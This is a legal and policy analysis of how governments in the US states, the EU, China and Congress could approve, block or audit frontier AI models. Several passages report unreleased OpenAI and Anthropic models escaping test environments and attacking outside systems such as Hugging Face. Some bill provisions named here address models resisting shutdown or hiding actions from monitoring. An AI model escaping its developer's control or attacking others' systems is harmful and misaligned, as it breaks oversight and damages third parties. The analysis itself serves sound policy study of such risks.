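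That ban does not appear to have survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with language similar to California's, which contains no such ban, but kept several original provisions. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) summarises the final duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. Large developers must also "adhere to" their published frameworks, so failing to follow them can be unlawful in New York too.

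The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company in San Francisco can't avoid it simply by keeping its staff and servers out of New York. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

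New York has also put the Act in the hands of its Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising large companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department will have broad power to write rules and enforce the Act. It could use its rules to demand more detailed disclosures, but would find it harder to use them to restore a deployment ban that the legislature had removed.

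Both state laws remain in place only as long as Congress doesn't override them.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which for a frontier model is normally its developer. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, this threshold, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer before launching. Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

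*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can first demand documents and information under Article 91, then evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission does not always have to take these steps in that order. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it already has is insufficient. To investigate a systemic risk, it can start with an evaluation once it has consulted a board of representatives from the member states. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can demand measures to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated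 concern". Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model need only be "necessary and appropriate". A formal dialogue with the provider is optional throughout.

The Commission's most drastic power, to order a model's withdrawal, has the fewest written preconditions. But EU courts require regulators to act proportionately, so a provider could challenge a withdrawal order if milder measures would have worked. The Commission must also normally give the provider at least 10 working days to comment before imposing a measure, unless the matter is urgent.

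When the European Commission evaluates a model, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what they tested. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but it must consider any contracts an expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

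The same regulation gives the Commission a faster way to block a model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence so far suggests the provider broke the Act. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

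A developer could challenge this emergency power. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither provision mentions taking a model off the market, and EU law doesn't let the Commission use an implementing measure to add to the law it implements. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation merely sets out how to use that power in an emergency.

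Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that ignores a request to withdraw a model up to 3% of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article sets the same maximum for every breach it covers, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access. He calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

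Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures, but with fines of that size a request is in practice an order. The request applies to the EU market, so a developer could comply and keep selling the model elsewhere.

The Commission's staffing may limit it more than its legal powers do. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and says few independent evaluators are qualified to assess them. He cites a report that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

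### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

The answer could determine what the Commission can do about the attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during tests. Article 2(6), one of the Act's two relevant exemptions, excludes models that a company specifically develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that this exemption is narrow, because a model that a company trains to sell later, or uses to run its business, wouldn't have research as its sole purpose.

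Article 2(8) helps developers more, because it excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and being tested, so OpenAI could rely on the plain wording. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which doesn't easily describe an accidental escape.

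Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different reading from a Commission official. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This makes sense as policy, since a company shouldn't escape responsibility for an attack because it called the activity a test. But a provider places a model on the market by supplying it for use or distribution, and OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face.

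Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing those models as well as selling them. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such models on the EU market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies would answer that Article 2(8) still exempts tests of each new model until its release. Both arguments are consistent with the wording, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

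### Where the Commission's inquiries stand

By early December the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information but had not opened formal proceedings against either. It first used its new powers at the end of August, when it asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned.

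On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She also said that several US states were investigating, but did not say under which laws. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

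On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, but might not decide until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine, but would not by itself remove any model from the market. The Commission can restrict a model without opening proceedings first.

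Virkkunen has said that companies shouldn't put their own systems on the market if they consider them very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This is a political view, and developers have no duty to act on it until the Commission turns it into a formal measure.

### China's clearance for public services

China regulates public chatbots through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators treat almost any chatbot open to the public in mainland China as such a service.

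A company applies first to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, and the national office makes the final decision. The technical standard for the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Much of the test concerns political and other prohibited content, so a model that is good at finding software flaws could still pass.

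Formally, this is an assessment and a registration, but companies treat it as a licence. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public in August 2023 only after the government had cleared it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) also describes the system as a licensing regime. After launch, the authorities can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation, and can have Chinese network operators block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

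The measures exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they give regulators little authority over internal deployment. They also don't clearly apply to a company that only publishes weights, because it isn't running a service.

### China's proposed controls on exporting weights

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Exporters would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of the most powerful models. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model would qualify if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), or ranked in the global top 10 for certain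 capabilities.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model is estimated to have reached the first threshold, but that four exceed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The third test is much harder to apply because the draft doesn't name an official ranking, and a model might qualify by reaching the top 10 on a single measure, such as safety or how often it is used.

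What a company sends abroad matters as much as the model's power. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, explains how the proposal would treat different ways of offering the same restricted model:

- **Hosted access from China:** A foreign customer could use the model over the internet without the developer needing an export licence.
- **Weights for a foreign customer:** The developer would need a licence, even if it kept the intellectual property.
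- **The developer's own cloud abroad:** Moving the weights would count as an export, but the developer could qualify for an automatic licence.
- **A lightweight version on a phone or computer:** This would generally fall outside the controls, though the ministry hasn't fully defined it.

The proposal thus settles for China whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The US Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic left this question open.

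The draft doesn't ban open-weight releases. It excludes technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry says new open-source releases can get automatic licences. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's explanation that exports in this category could basically go ahead as soon as the company reported them. The government would still learn about a powerful model before its weights became public. It could also make licences harder to get later, which would give it real power to decide whether to approve a release. In ChinaTalk's view, companies now have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

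One part of China's proposed changes to its export controls took effect on 16 October, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal on 3 December. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before they export any technology on the draft list, and licensing weights to a foreign customer counts as exporting. An account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. For now the government is mainly collecting information, and at least these two releases went ahead within a week.

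### How the jurisdictions compare

The UK relies on developers agreeing to let its AI Security Institute test their models. The institute has no legal power to approve or block a release.

| Law | Power to approve? | Power to block? | Information and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No express power; an injunction under other state law is untested | Published frameworks and incident reports; up to $1 million per violation |
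| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | The original deployment ban appears to be gone | Similar duties, with faster incident reports; up to $1 million per violation |
| EU, AI Act | No | Yes, by requiring restriction, withdrawal or recall, or through urgent interim measures | Documents and access to the model; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, public services | Yes, in practice | Yes, by suspending or blocking a service | Security assessment and registration |
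| China, export proposal | Yes, for listed technology, but often automatic | Yes, by refusing a licence or prohibiting an export | Registration already required |
| UK | No | No | Voluntary testing |

A developer must comply with the law both where it is based and where its users are. In June 2026 the European Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, so it couldn't have ordered Claude Fable 5 off the EU market. European users still lost access to the model because of a US government order.

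People could use DeepSeek's R1 freely in one country while a regulator in another stopped the service based on it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence and offered the model through its chatbot, which was open to the public in China and the United States. Italy's data protection authority asked what DeepSeek did with users' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, using EU privacy law, not the AI Act. The order covered DeepSeek's handling of data, so it didn't stop anyone in Italy from downloading R1 and running it on their own computer.

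## What a lawful power to block would need

Congress could probably write a law that lets federal officials block dangerous AI models and that would survive in court. The law would have to say clearly when officials could block a model and let the developer challenge the decision quickly. In 2026 officials instead relied on statutes about exports and military purchasing, which Congress had written for other purposes. Several bills and drafts would create a dedicated power, but they differ on whether the government should review a model before release or step in only when it finds a danger.

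### Why the power has to come from Congress

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and the Supreme Court has made it harder to find new powers in old statutes. Under its major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to move the electricity industry from coal to cleaner sources. An official who tried to use the export rules to create a licensing system for AI would face the same objection. The doctrine would be less likely to defeat an order against a single model, because that is a smaller claim of power.

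Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a 40-year practice that the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). If the Commerce Department again argued that using a hosted model is an export, a judge would decide the question independently. Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency. A new Act could tell the department to decide by regulation which models are dangerous enough to cover, and courts would then mainly check that it had stayed within the limits of its authority and had good reasons.

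Alex Mark and Aaron Scher's *Governing AI R&D* also concludes that approval regulation would need new legislation. One of its examples is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. A similar system for AI could require approval before training and again before release. Mark and Scher worry that agencies write rules too slowly for a technology that changes this fast.

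### Is releasing a model speech?

A government order that stops speech in advance is called a prior restraint, and courts distrust it more than punishment after the fact. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher explain that the government can justify a prior restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

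The best-known case on software is *Bernstein*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence. A federal district court ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. *Bernstein* may therefore persuade other courts but doesn't bind them.

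Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on the difference between source code, which people read, and object code, which instructs a machine. The *Bernstein* panel did not decide whether object code is protected, so Mark and Scher's conclusion about weights is an inference from the case, not part of its holding. They also expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help, but not to give the model its own speech rights.

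The Cato Institute argues that developing and using models is expressive. Developers do choose how a model discusses politics or religion, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. But a model can also find flaws in a bank's software, which has little to do with expressing a view. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program could do rather than any idea in it.

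Under that reasoning, a law aimed at models that can attack computer networks would have a good chance of surviving, even if a court treated weights as speech. A law that let officials hold back a model because of its political answers would probably fail. Mark and Scher also consider classifying dangerous AI research, as US law already does with nuclear secrets. That would be harder to defend because it would stop scientists from publishing ideas.

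### The safeguards a licensing scheme needs

A licensing scheme that affects speech can be lawful if its procedures are fair. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films because a cinema owner could wait too long for a court to review a ban. That case and ordinary administrative law suggest that a scheme for AI models should have:

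- a definite standard, so that officials can't refuse a model for reasons the law doesn't mention
- a short deadline for the decision, and a rule for what happens if officials miss it
- written reasons, based on evidence that the developer can see and answer
- prompt review by a court, preferably with the government having to prove its case

If releasing a model isn't speech, the Constitution requires less of a power to block the release. A developer could still claim a right to fair procedure if the law entitled it to release a model that met certain conditions. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to spell out what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

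### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Press accounts differ on whether the bill would let the government halt a model, perhaps because most of it concerns published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports.

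As in SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" but doesn't specify how likely the harm must be.

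The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger can't wait. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of that request and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.

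To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The order must state what would end it. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

These provisions supply most of the safeguards above, but court review comes late. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before a final order, a court can hear only a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. The government could therefore use a provisional order to take a model offline for 45 days without a judge examining the evidence. The export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was in force for 18 days, so a provisional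 order could have covered the whole period.

An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and continued to deploy the model in concert with the developer. That would probably cover a cloud company serving its own copy, and it would help when a licensee ignores a developer's safety halt. A stranger who had already downloaded published weights would be much harder to reach.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken substantially on that ground. The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might reach informal pressure. But officials could still give a different reason for restricting a model. In his June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would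 use Claude, and a court might treat this as a separate ground.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, argues that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, but an emergency order would require a catastrophic risk. The criticism is partly right, but it overlooks that the US attorney general could seek an injunction to make large developers comply with their own safety frameworks, as the bill would require. If a framework forbade releasing a model without certain safeguards, a judge could stop the release without finding that a catastrophe was imminent.

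The bill's coverage is a less obvious weakness. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9917) that deals mainly with incidents that have already happened. It would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to use those abilities in proportion to the danger.

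An incident counts if a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also counts if the system resists a shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring or escapes control, even if it does no damage. These triggers are easier to meet than the FRONTIER Act's, but the government generally has to wait for something to go wrong.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this exempts the July attack on Hugging Face, since its models were being tested at the time. Officials could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. Congress could avoid that dispute by ending the exclusion when a model affects an outside system.

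Under Lieu's bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be considered denied. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a shutdown could last much longer than officials' evidence justified.

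### Review before release

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat, New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (Republican, New York) would require the government to review a covered model before its release. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

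The review would take 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy without the NSA's approval.

An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their most powerful models before putting them on the market. The bill text on Congress.wiki forbids deployment by developers that don't comply and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day.

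### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill to lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. CNA reports that the trigger would be a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

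The draft bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. If the final wording were that broad, it might protect developers from another export order even when officials gave a reason other than catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's version is narrower.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the law Anthropic has drafted would regulate Anthropic itself. After losing two models to an export order, the company has an obvious interest in limiting who can issue the next one. The public also has an interest in making one department responsible, because a developer then knows whose decision to challenge. The high threshold is harder to defend, because a model that could shut down a hospital's computers might be too dangerous to release even if it threatened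 neither 50 people nor $1 billion of damage.

Amodei's November outline goes further than his company's draft. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, giving evaluators time to find a problem before the new model could influence the next one. The outline is not a bill, so Congress would still have to decide who could shorten the wait and how a developer could appeal.

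| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | An incident, such as 10 deaths, $100 million of damage or loss of control | First release or a substantial modification | Same harm figures as the FRONTIER Act |
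| Main deadlines | Provisional order: 45 days; final order: 90 days, renewable | Five days to answer a request to reconsider | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| If the government misses them | The order lapses | The request fails and the order stands | The developer may deploy | The model stays available until a judge acts |
| Court review | District court after a final order; some constitutional claims sooner | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | None reported | A judge decides before any suspension |
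| Internal use | Covered, as is development | Unclear for a model the company never offers to others | Review is tied to release | Apparently covered |
| State law | Limits state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Leaves state safety laws in place | No effect reported | Overrides some state laws on the same three subjects |

### Approve first, or stop a model after a finding?

The case for approval before release is that the government can't stop a danger it doesn't know about. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace a government review, and that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the job. Developers also have a reason to cooperate with a review, because they want a quick answer. The Institute for Law & AI reports that senior administration officials had considered mandatory licensing modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's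 approval of drugs.

Requiring approval would also delay every covered model, including the many that turn out to be safe. Officials would need enough skilled staff to test them all, and a cautious reviewer could keep asking for changes. The delay could deprive hospitals and software companies of useful tools, and it would be harder on a small developer than on OpenAI. An approval requirement is also more open to a First Amendment challenge, because it restrains every release before the government has found anything wrong.

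If the government must make a finding before it can block a model, developers can release safe models without waiting. Anthropic's version has the strongest protection against abuse, because an independent judge sees the evidence before the model goes offline. The FRONTIER Act is faster, because the Secretary can act alone and face a court later. That speed matters if a model is already attacking computer networks, but it also makes a mistaken or politically motivated order easier to issue.

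An order issued after a finding works much better for hosted models than for open-weight releases. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that releases a deployed model's weights must publish a new transparency report, but it can do so at the time of release. The Secretary might not learn of the release until thousands of people had the weights. A sensible compromise would require a short review before an open-weight release and let the developer publish if the government missed its deadline. It would rely on emergency orders for models that their developers could still switch off.

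### The fight over state law

Industry wants a federal law that would replace, or preempt, state AI rules. Congress can do this, but a president can't do it alone. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of a civil liberties group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to override those laws. The group is right about the president. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only within powers that Congress has given it.

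The House proposal has already changed several times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June discussion draft from Obernolte, Trahan and four other members that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce privacy and consumer law, and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

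Most of the duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern two of those subjects, disclosure and incident reports. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such obligations, which suggests it would apply to laws already in force. A state could reply that a duty it imposed before the federal Act isn't "new". The sponsors should settle this in the text so that developers know whether they still have to obey SB 53.

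Rep. Jay Obernolte argues in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warns that conflicting rules are especially costly for small companies. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about a bill that covers only the largest models.

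Opponents fear that a weak federal law would stop states from responding to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, which has no time limit. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he and the bill's supporters may disagree less than they appear to.

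On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that they would override weaker state laws but not those that protect the public more strongly. States could then still act if Congress were slow. But companies would face different rules in different states, and courts would have to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one when each was stricter in some respects.

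Anthropic said in June that Congress shouldn't override state law unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its October draft would override some state laws. The two positions are consistent only if the law Congress passes is at least as strong as the company's proposals.

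### What the new Congress may do

None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill only on 10 November. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

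Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would protect stronger state laws and require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI to help build new models with little human involvement. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, also plans to help write AI bills.

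In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been working on a bill about catastrophic risks. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on an unpublished draft. Some members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, while Representative Ro Khanna called for certification of new models and a new federal agency.

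Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have to win over at least four Republicans there. Trump could also veto it. His administration has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would be hard to reconcile with letting every state add stricter rules.

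## Whether evaluators and auditors have authority behind them

Unclear authority undermines outside review of frontier models. A reviewer can find a serious danger and report it to a company that has no duty to respond, whether the company chose to have the review or the law required it. But clear authority isn't enough. US aviation officials had full legal power to ground Boeing's 737 MAX after a crash in 2018, but they let it keep flying until after a second crash.

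American developers choose most of their own evaluators and auditors, because Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would give these reviewers legal duties.

### Money, access and a duty to act

An outside review can fail in three ways, and solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. The reviewer may depend on the developer for income and soften bad news to win the next contract. It may lack access to what it needs, such as the unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or records of how staff use the model. Or it may produce a sound finding that nobody is required to act on.

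METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, took no payment from developers for its evaluations as of 2025, although it accepted free use of their models. It still needed their permission to test models before release. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5, read its reasoning and ask about its training before releasing the model in August 2025. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR also had no power to delay the launch.

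Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, employees raised security concerns that the company ignored, according to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Those employees had better access than any outsider, and an outside evaluator with the same information could have been ignored too.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

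AI executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

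Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

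The promise covers training, so the reviewers could in principle catch a danger before anyone outside the company uses the model. But the accord omits most of what would make an audit credible. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no qualifications, independence standards or testing methods for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish the results. The government also won't choose or approve the auditors. A company could comply by hiring either specialists to attack its model or a firm that only checks its paperwork.

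The board committee's job comes closest to a duty to act. Its members are to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee could meet that standard by approving a release and a plan to fix the problem afterwards, since the accord sets no deadline and doesn't mention delaying a model. The accord also doesn't require the board to give the committee power over releases. Other agreements already give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee such power. At Meta, a committee that blocked a release against Mark Zuckerberg's wishes would be defying the stockholder who controls the election of directors.

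On 3 December the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. By the end of the month each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

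These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has started, but no date applies to the audit itself (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A developer could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next day. The board committee might also hold its January meeting before the auditor has found anything.

In December, the White House described the auditor's task as monitoring model safety. Under the narrower September text, the auditor checks only whether the company's controls are operating as intended. An auditor could truthfully report that every control worked even though the model was too dangerous to release. A developer's contract with its auditor should therefore specify whether the auditor must assess the model's safety or only the company's controls.

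### Outside review under Anthropic's policy

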